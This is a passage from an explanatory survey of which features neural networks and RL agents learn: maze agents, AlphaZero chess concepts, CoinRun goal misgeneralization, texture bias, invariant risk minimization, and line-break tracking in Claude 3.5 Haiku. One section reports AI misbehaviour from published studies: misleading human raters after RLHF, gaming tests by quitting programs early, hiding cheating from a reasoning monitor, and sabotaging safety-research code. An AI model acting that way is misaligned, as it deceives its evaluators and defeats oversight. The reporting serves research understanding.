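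A DQN also learns by repeatedly reusing stored memories of earlier moves, while PPO learns from what its current policy does. To check whether this caused the difference in grouping, the researchers trained a network with Deep SARSA, which learns values like a DQN but from its current behaviour like PPO. They used a smaller maze with random starting positions and retrained the other two networks on it. The SARSA network grouped positions by symmetry, as the DQN did, so learning from current behaviour does not by itself lead to PPO's grouping. But the SARSA network also received extra rewards based on its distance from the goal. Symmetric positions are equally far from the goal, so these rewards might have encouraged the grouping.

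During training, each network's activity first became more similar across all positions, and then only the similarities that suited its method remained. The characteristic groupings appeared before performance peaked, so they were not just a by-product of continued training after the networks had mastered the maze. This timing does not show that the groupings caused the improvement.

#### Symmetry or value

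Halvagal and colleagues describe the DQN as learning the symmetries of the task, but they acknowledge that in this maze the symmetry groups coincide with the pattern of values. A network that represented only distance from the goal would give the same result. A better test would include positions that have the same value but are not otherwise equivalent. If a DQN also gave these positions similar internal states, it would be grouping by value, as the map of Space Invaders suggests. Symmetric positions would then have similar internal states only because their values are equal.

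The researchers' tests in other games do not settle this, because they compared mirror-image situations, which also have the same value. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Only the DQN gave mirror-image situations more similar states than random pairs, but both networks strongly grouped situations by the action they took. In the table-tennis game Pong, the DQN's states were only slightly more similar for mirror-image screens than for random pairs, and PPO's grouping by action was clear only in the last layers. The two methods therefore still differed in these games, but less clearly than in the maze.

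#### Moving to another game

An agent's categories matter more when the task changes. Halvagal and colleagues expected a DQN to transfer its learning better than PPO, because a symmetry may hold in several games while the right action for a given screen differs from game to game. They trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer and trained them on another. This table compares their average scores on the second game with those of agents that had no earlier training:

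| First game | Second game | DQN without and with earlier training | PPO without and with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15, 4.90 | 5.13, 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15, 5.45 | 5.13, 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78, 12.69 | 2.12, −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78, 5.89 | 2.12, −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27, 19.29 | 15.72, 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27, 20.17 | 15.72, 16.82 |

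Earlier training noticeably raised the DQN's score in four of the six cases and PPO's in only one. However, each average comes from three runs, and most of the DQN's gains are small compared with the variation in its scores. The DQN's largest change was a drop in score when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong.

The researchers attribute that loss to the direction of the symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Breakout also has a vertical symmetry and the DQN gained slightly when it moved from Breakout to Pong. The results also don't show that grouping by symmetry caused the better transfer, since DQN and PPO differ in other ways. The researchers suggest testing whether PPO transfers better when it is trained to group symmetric situations.

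#### A language model in the maze

Halvagal and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model released in 2024, on a version of the maze with 15 junctions. They described the junctions and the connections between them in text and asked the model to find its way to a goal from different starting points. They numbered the junctions randomly, so the numbers gave no clue to the layout. The model did not learn from reward during the test, and its weights stayed fixed.

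The researchers described the same maze in six formats, including a shuffled list of connections and a tree diagram made of text characters. In every format, the model's internal activity was similar for starting points that had the same best move. Symmetric junctions are also equally deep in the tree, so the researchers checked whether the model's activity was more similar for them than for other junctions at the same depth. It clearly was when the model received the diagram, and to a lesser extent when the list of connections followed the order of the tree, but not clearly in the other formats. The DQN and PPO networks had acquired their groupings over many games, whereas the language model's grouping changed with the wording of the task.

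This result comes from one model and one small maze. The measure of similarity might also miss groupings that take another form, and it assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. The researchers have no general theory that predicts which groupings a learning method will produce. Their clearest result comes from the large maze, where two agents were equally good at earning the same reward but had very different internal categories. Predicting which features an agent will represent requires knowing what it has to compute in order to learn, as well as its environment and goal.

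### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In a maze, researchers can list the useful groupings beforehand. Nobody can do this for chess, but players have developed a large vocabulary of concepts over centuries, such as king safety. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search selects and the actual results of the games.

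McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. To score each concept automatically, they took some scoring functions from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with human knowledge built in, and wrote more than 100 others. For each concept, they trained a *probe*, a formula for predicting the concept's score from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new ones.

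Probes predicted many of the concepts well, including whether a player was in check and whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move. They did much worse with the raw position or an untrained network, so AlphaZero's training had made the information easier to extract. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Accuracy usually stopped improving with depth about halfway through the network's 20 main blocks of layers.

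A successful probe shows that the network's activity correlates with a concept but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only the number of each kind of piece, they found that after about 128,000 training steps the relative worth of the pieces approached the values taught in chess books. The balance of pieces mattered to AlphaZero's evaluations early in training, while king safety and piece mobility became important later. These results are still correlations, but they connect the concepts to the network's output.

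Training runs that learned from wins and losses did not always reach the same preferences. In a well-known opening, Black can reply with a knight move or a pawn move, which experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs ended with a network that gave the knight move a probability of around 90%, and the other two ended with a similar preference for the pawn move. If the moves are equally good, game results don't favor either, so the preference depends on chance events early in training. An error-correction rule can similarly divide the weight in different ways between two features that always occur together.

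Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero's later layers did not match any concept they could identify. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also found human concepts harder to detect in the deeper layers of a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The later layers might discard a concept once earlier layers have used it, or encode it in a form that the tests cannot detect. They might also contain useful concepts that people have no name for.

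### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. They began with positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied the best sequence of moves and some worse alternatives.

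The researchers then looked for a set of weights on the network's internal activity that gave a higher total at each step of the best sequence than at the corresponding step of the worse ones. They preferred sets with mostly zero weights. Each set was a candidate concept, a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished a good plan from a bad one, and finding it didn't require anyone to name the concept or label examples.

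Many candidates could have been accidents of a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could improve another player. They found other positions in which the same weights favoured the best plan. The other player was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

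Students that trained on examples of a concept improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions. This suggests that some of the benefit came from the examples being more instructive in general, whatever the concept.

To select concepts that were new to people, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. The test of novelty is indirect because it uses AlphaZero's internal activity to judge what human games contain, rather than testing what players know.

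Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation or name for the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
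|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then moved the bishop to the central square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so several moves later White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed where it was. By the usual count, White gives up nine points' worth of pieces for six. A player who relies on that count would have little reason to notice the pawn.

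Strong players know the ideas in this plan, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, so it is hard to know what the grandmasters learned. They may have learned the concept from examples, as people often do before they can put a category into words. They may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet move that breaks the usual rules.

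The researchers acknowledge this possibility, although they think players of this strength already look for unusual moves. The study was small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. It also had no comparison group, such as other grandmasters who studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the test puzzles. If such a group had improved less, it would be much clearer that the four champions had learned the concepts themselves.

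## Agents and image classifiers that learned the wrong feature

An artificial agent's training score, like the grandmasters' scores on AlphaZero's puzzles, may not show what the agent has learned, because several features could explain the same success. Researchers can find out which ones the agent learned by changing the task so that those features no longer occur together.

### The coin at the end of the level

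*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, and the level ends when the character gets it, dies or runs out of time. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on thousands of different ones.

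Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels using PPO, the policy-gradient method from the maze study. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only when it happened to run into it. Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them as though it had a different goal.

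Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It got the coin in 59% of them, but a program that moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

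Koch and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels had the coin in a random place. The higher this percentage was, the less often the agents later ran to the end without the coin. Even 2% cut these failures by about two thirds.

In the original training, the coin and the end of the level always occurred together, so the agent had no way to learn that the coin mattered and the end of the level did not. When two features always occur together, error correction can put the weight on either one without causing a mistake.

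The agent had learned more than one wrong feature. Koch and colleagues compared its estimates of value with its moves. The estimated value was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The value estimate tracked the wall, while the policy was closer to "move right". As in the maze study, what a network represents depends partly on what it has to compute.

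In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent scored higher when it could ask a supervisor for help. But if its internal activity determined when to ask, the agent tended to ask only after it had gone wrong. That activity did not seem to represent the coin at all, so the agent had no internal signal that the coin had moved.

### What breaks the tie

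When feedback favours neither of two features, something else determines which one a system learns. Koch and colleagues suggest that their agent learned to go right because that is a simpler policy than seeking the coin. An agent that goes right can do much the same thing everywhere, without first having to find the coin on the screen. They found a similar preference in an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

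They also trained an agent to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, so it couldn't rely on position. When offered a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar test with many agents in a simpler maze. Retraining an agent with the same procedure but different random starting connections and levels could change which feature it preferred. Chance can therefore determine which of two equally useful features an agent learns, as it determined which of two equally good chess moves AlphaZero came to prefer.

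Three other influences are easy to confuse because they often favour the same feature. They are how easily a network can detect a feature before training, how simple the feature is to compute, and which feature the network learns first.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied ease of detection using pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some training sets, two of these features always matched, so every triangle might be red, and either feature was enough to give the right answer. After training, the researchers used probes to measure how accurately they could read each feature from the network's internal activity. They could read colour much better than shape when those two matched, and shape much better than texture. The network sometimes carried less information about the neglected feature than before training.

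Untrained networks showed the same order. Even their random connections pass on some information about a picture, and they passed on colour best. Presumably this led the network to learn to use colour first, and once it could get every answer right that way, few errors remained to strengthen its use of other features.

A second experiment tested whether a network would favor a simple feature over a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a network could read with a single layer of connections. The other half carried a harder one that, like Shepard's Type II categories, required the network to combine inputs. The hard feature matched the right answer 90% of the time, but the network still relied mainly on the easy one when that matched only 80% of the time. Simplicity can therefore outweigh reliability, as well as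 decide between equally reliable features. But the easy feature was also easier to read from the untrained network, so this experiment does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of ease of detection.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated the effect of a feature's simplicity from the effect of the order in which features are learned. They trained networks to compute two features through separate outputs, so a network could not use one feature in place of the other. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so changing any one of the four reversed the answer. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity.

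When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close, so the order of learning explains only part of the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute the hard feature in many ways, using different combinations of the four inputs as intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted all the activity related to those four inputs.

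This resembles Kamin's blocking, except that his rats did not need the second cue, while these networks needed and used both features. How strongly a network represents a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses that feature. Someone who plotted only the two main patterns in these networks' activity would see two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and might conclude that the networks had not learned the hard one.

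### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues studied networks that had learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They made test pictures whose shape came from one thing and texture from another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is

shape bias = *N*<sub>shape</sub> / (*N*<sub>shape</sub> + *N*<sub>texture</sub>)

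where *N*<sub>shape</sub> is the number of pictures that it classified by shape and *N*<sub>texture</sub> the number that it classified by texture. Other answers do not count. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a shape bias of about 22%, while people's was about 96%.

Both features had predicted the category well in training, since photographs of elephants show both their skin and their outline. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This kept the shapes but made the textures useless for telling categories apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of about 81%, so the original network's preference for texture was not due to an inability to learn shapes.

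Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture when the two always matched, so networks do not prefer texture in all pictures. Their objects were artificial, and the shapes may have been easier to detect than the outlines of animals in cluttered photographs.

Standard networks still favour texture over shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ResNet-50 and similar networks typically choose texture in 70–80% of cases where the two conflict. But some vision models now favour shape. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a much larger network trained on far more pictures.

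Changing the training images of smaller networks can have a similar effect. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks trained on line drawings and then colour photographs classified images by shape more often than networks trained only on photographs. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks also came to rely on shape when their training images changed roughly as eyesight does between infancy and adulthood.

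A network's shape bias can rise just because texture has less influence on it, even if it perceives shape no better. *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture from the backgrounds of the test pictures. Ordinary networks' shape bias rose about as much as it does after training on repainted photographs, although neither the networks nor the shapes had changed.

The test pictures are also hard to interpret. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people's agreement about what the pictures showed was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a clearer set of pictures, where agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, networks trained on ImageNet identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they could use both.

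*The Shape of Events* (2026) combines the conflict test with a shuffling test. The researchers retrained a texture-based network in a way that favored the use of edges, and it then chose shape much more often in the conflict test. They also cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, as experimenters had done with photographs for pigeons. Shuffling reduced the retrained network's accuracy more than the original's, which suggests that the retrained network depended more on how the parts of a picture fit together. The researchers describe the result only as a shift in preference, because a network that chooses shape when shape and texture conflict may still use texture at other times.

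### Making rare evidence count

A few displaced coins changed what the CoinRun agents learned, but a training set can contain too few such examples to make a difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem using a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the mouse's average score is within 0.02 points of the best possible, the mouse may never correct the mistake.

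The researchers propose choosing mazes by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. A second program looks for mazes with high regret, and the agent trains on those. When a mouse goes to the corner, regret is zero if the cheese is there and high if it isn't, so the program keeps producing mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if both programs perform well enough. An agent whose worst-case regret is within a small amount of the lowest possible will score within the same amount of the best possible on any mixture of the mazes. In experiments, agents trained by current versions of this method pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random mazes, but some still did. The proof also assumes that the designer can create the mazes that matter and that the reward is correct in them.

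An agent sometimes learns to value the wrong thing even when its rewards distinguish it from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can pick up shields for protection, but they earn no points. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Its rewards had distinguished apples from shields from the start, but valuing shields too highly had lowered its score only slightly in short games. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

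### Features with a stable link to the outcome

Another proposed remedy is to compare training data from different places or times. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and the label "cow" differs between the two countries, while a cow's shape is linked to the label in the same way in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method designed to find features whose link to the label stays the same.

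The "risk" *R* is a network's average penalty for wrong predictions. Ordinary training combines all the data and minimises the total. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the data from each environment *e* separate. It looks for a representation Φ and a classifier *w* that

minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* applied to Φ)

on the condition that no other classifier using the same representation would do better in any of the environments. This is hard to solve directly, so in practice the network's output is Φ itself, and training minimises

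Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²]

Here *w* is a number that multiplies all the network's predictions. If stronger or weaker predictions would reduce the risk in some environment, the slope there is not zero, which adds a penalty. λ sets the size of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the researchers deliberately gave a quarter of the pictures the wrong label. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test. A network that used only the digit could be right 75% of the time everywhere, while one that used only the colour would average 85% in training and 10% in the test. The networks achieved these accuracies:

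| Training method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network mainly used the colour, while the IRM network mainly used the digit and did almost as well in the test as a network given no colour information.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the task enough to work out the penalty by hand. The digit, the colour and the label are each +1 or −1, and the risk is half the average squared error. The best prediction from the digit alone is 0.5 × digit, because the digit matches the label 75% of the time and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The best prediction from the colour alone is 0.7 × colour, because the colour matches the label 85% of the time across both training sets and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

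With this kind of risk, the slope is the average of the squared prediction minus the average of the prediction times the label. For the digit, it is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 in both sets. For the colour, it is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.07 in the first set and 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.07 in the second.

| | Digit only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when colour matches 80% of labels | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Risk when colour matches 90% of labels | 0.375 | 0.185 |
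| Slopes in the two training sets | 0 and 0 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Risk in the test | 0.375 | 1.305 |

Without a penalty, a classifier that uses colour has a lower total risk in training than one that uses the digit, 0.51 compared with 0.75. The penalty adds λ × (0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.0098λ to the colour classifier's total and nothing to the digit classifier's. If these were the only two choices, IRM would select the digit classifier once λ exceeded about 24.5.

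### Why the remedy often fails

With slightly different numbers, a predictor can use both digit and colour and still avoid the penalty. Kamath and colleagues let the digit match the label 90% of the time, and the colour 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other. The predictor that avoids the penalty makes a strong prediction (0.96) when the digit and colour agree, and a weak one (0.29) in the digit's favour when they disagree. Multiplying all these predictions by the same number would not improve them in either set, so both slopes are zero.

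Practical IRM selects this predictor because its training risk is lower than the digit-only predictor's. When the colour matches only 10% of the labels, its risk is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the digit alone. All three predictors still choose the category that the digit indicates, so the problem is their confidence. The ideal form of IRM would use the digit alone here, but the practical form does not, even with an unlimited number of training sets.

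Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed a more general mathematical model of the problem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They concluded that IRM fails to find the best stable predictor more often than it succeeds, and that in their setting it does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training.

Tests on images have also been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, compared methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found that careful ordinary training did as well as the best method. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the original IRM program did no better than ordinary training on a different set of coloured digits.

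Even with the usual coloured digits, the result depends on how the researchers run the test. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, on reversed colours, ordinary training reaches 21.1% accuracy and IRM 21.5%, far below the original 66.9%. The choice of λ may explain much of the difference. If researchers choose the λ that gives the highest accuracy on pictures like the training ones, they will get a network that uses colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in those pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method of this kind is incomplete without a way to make such choices.

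*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) defends IRM, arguing that whether it outperforms ordinary training depends on how the data arise. When only the distribution of inputs changes between environments, neither method has a clear advantage. When some features are effects of the label, as colour is in the digits task, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the right answer.

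Others have tried to repair the penalty. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of running IRM on coloured digits gave a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing. A network gets exactly this loss (ln 2) by always giving each of the two categories a probability of 50%. The loss was the same in both because the predictions didn't depend on the image, which also made them useless for classifying digits. On one version of the task, the repaired method reduced the test loss to 0.29, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training.

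Despite these repairs, recent papers still report problems with the original method. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as generalising poorly in both theory and experiments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that the usual penalty does not reliably make predictions stable, and proposes another repair. The underlying idea is still in use. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) adapts it to language models that learn to reason from another model's examples.

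Every version of the method needs differences between environments. If the colour had matched 85% of the labels in both training sets, its link to the label would have looked as stable as the digit's. The original CoinRun levels have the same problem, because the coin was at the end of every level. Someone has to collect or create data in which the unwanted feature relates differently to the label or goal, which is easiest if they already suspect which feature it is.

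### Learning what the grader rewards

The CoinRun agent received correct feedback that happened to fit two goals. Shah and colleagues give a similar example with Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They showed it ten dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown quantities and then worked out a sum, so a question came before every answer. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

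Feedback can also reward the wrong thing directly. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings or on automatic tests. A rater may approve of an answer because it sounds convincing, and a program may pass its tests without working.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the first problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 points for programming.

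It is harder to pass an automatic test just by making a good impression, but such tests can have gaps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to make its programs quit before the tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass. The model often mentioned such plans in its written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised these written plans to discourage cheating, the model eventually learned to cheat without writing them down, because the penalty applied to visible evidence of cheating rather than to the cheating itself.

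A model can also learn something broader from such rewards, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. The rewarded actions were much the same in both cases. Without that permission, though, they also went against what the user wanted, and the model seems to have learned that feature too.

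### Wrong for whom

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing an agent's behaviour with the goal its designer intended, without requiring the agent to represent any goal. On this definition, whether an agent has made an error depends partly on what its designer wanted. In *Colour versus Shape*, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. If the same network chooses the gem, that is a mistake if the designer wanted lines and correct if the designer wanted yellow things.

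The CoinRun agent did worse by a standard that does not depend on anyone's intentions, since the game's rule gave points only for the coin. But the agent could learn about that rule only through its rewards, and every reward it received also fitted the goal of reaching the end, so it had not misread its evidence. Because its past successes fitted both goals, a theory that derives what a state represents from past success may not determine whether the agent's states represented the coin or the end of the level.

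We have more reason to attribute the mistake to the learner when its own feedback favoured another feature. Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on a feature that predicted the correct answer 80% of the time, although another available feature did so 90% of the time. That was a failure regardless of what the researchers wanted, because the network would have made fewer errors on its own task by using the other feature.

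The feedback on the coloured digits rewarded the classifier for using colour, and the programming tests rewarded the agent for writing programs that quit early. Both learned what their training rewarded. A learner that followed its feedback more closely would do the same, so the designer has to change the training data or the test.

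## Language models that learn concepts by predicting text

A language model gets most of its training before anyone rewards it for an answer. In this first stage, called pretraining, it predicts each next word in a large collection of text. It takes no actions, and its predictions don't change the text. Any useful concepts it has by the end of pretraining must have come from prediction alone.

### Prediction as feedback

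A model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose, for simplicity, that every token is a whole word. The penalty for a prediction, called the *loss*, is

loss = −ln *P*(actual next word)

If the model gave the right word a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training changes every connection in the network slightly, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A connection from an internal signal to a word changes by

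Δ*w* = α × activity × (target − *P*(word))

where α is the learning rate, and the target is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. This is error correction again, with the text supplying the right answer every time.

Two lines of text are enough to show how this selects features. Suppose that a model has one internal signal for birds and another for the word "the", that "wings" and "wheels" are the only possible endings, and that all the weights start at zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights to "wings" change like this:

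| Line | Next word | Probability given to it | Loss | Weight from bird signal | Weight from "the" signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robin folded its | wings | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The lorry lost its | wheels | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The first line raises both weights. The second line cancels the gain for "the", which occurs in both lines, and leaves the bird signal's weight unchanged because no bird is present. If the robin line comes up again, the model gives "wings" a probability of 0.59, and the loss falls to 0.52.

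Training also changes the connections that produce the signals. Once the bird signal makes the model more likely to predict "wings", a stronger signal after "robin" would lower the loss further, so training strengthens the connections that lead from "robin" to the signal. Training strengthens any internal signal that improves predictions in the same way, even if it began as a nearly random pattern. Researchers who look inside networks call such signals features too, or internal features.

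The loss depends only on the probabilities, so a regularity in page layout counts as much as one about birds. Some of the clearest evidence about what models learn from prediction comes from page layout.

### How a model tracks the length of a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, which end where the next word would not fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only one number per token, which doesn't give the token's length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku nevertheless predicts the line breaks.

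In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with its space, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters, so the model continues on the same line. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word.

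The counting begins in attention heads, parts of the network that collect information from earlier tokens. Several heads in the first layer use the last line break as a starting point. Each head covers a different stretch of the line and estimates its length at about four characters per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. The combined output of five of these heads accounted for 93% of the variation in the true character count, and the combined output of 11 heads from the first two layers accounted for 97%.

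The network represents the character count with ten overlapping internal features. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells in mouse brains, each of which responds when the mouse is in a particular part of a track.

They also averaged the network's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. If the network stored the count as the strength of a single signal, neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the signal could become enormous. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using only a few dimensions.

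At each line break, other internal features record the length of the line that just ended, which gives the model the maximum width. Certain attention heads compare the current character count with this width by rotating the curve for the count until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then closest when the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for any width, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each. One such head may respond the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish all the distances.

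Near the network's output, the remaining space and the length of the predicted word vary along roughly perpendicular directions. This makes it easy to decide whether to break the line, because a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. About 91% of the time on real text, such a boundary gave a higher score to a place where the line broke than to one where it continued.

#### Tests of whether the model uses the count

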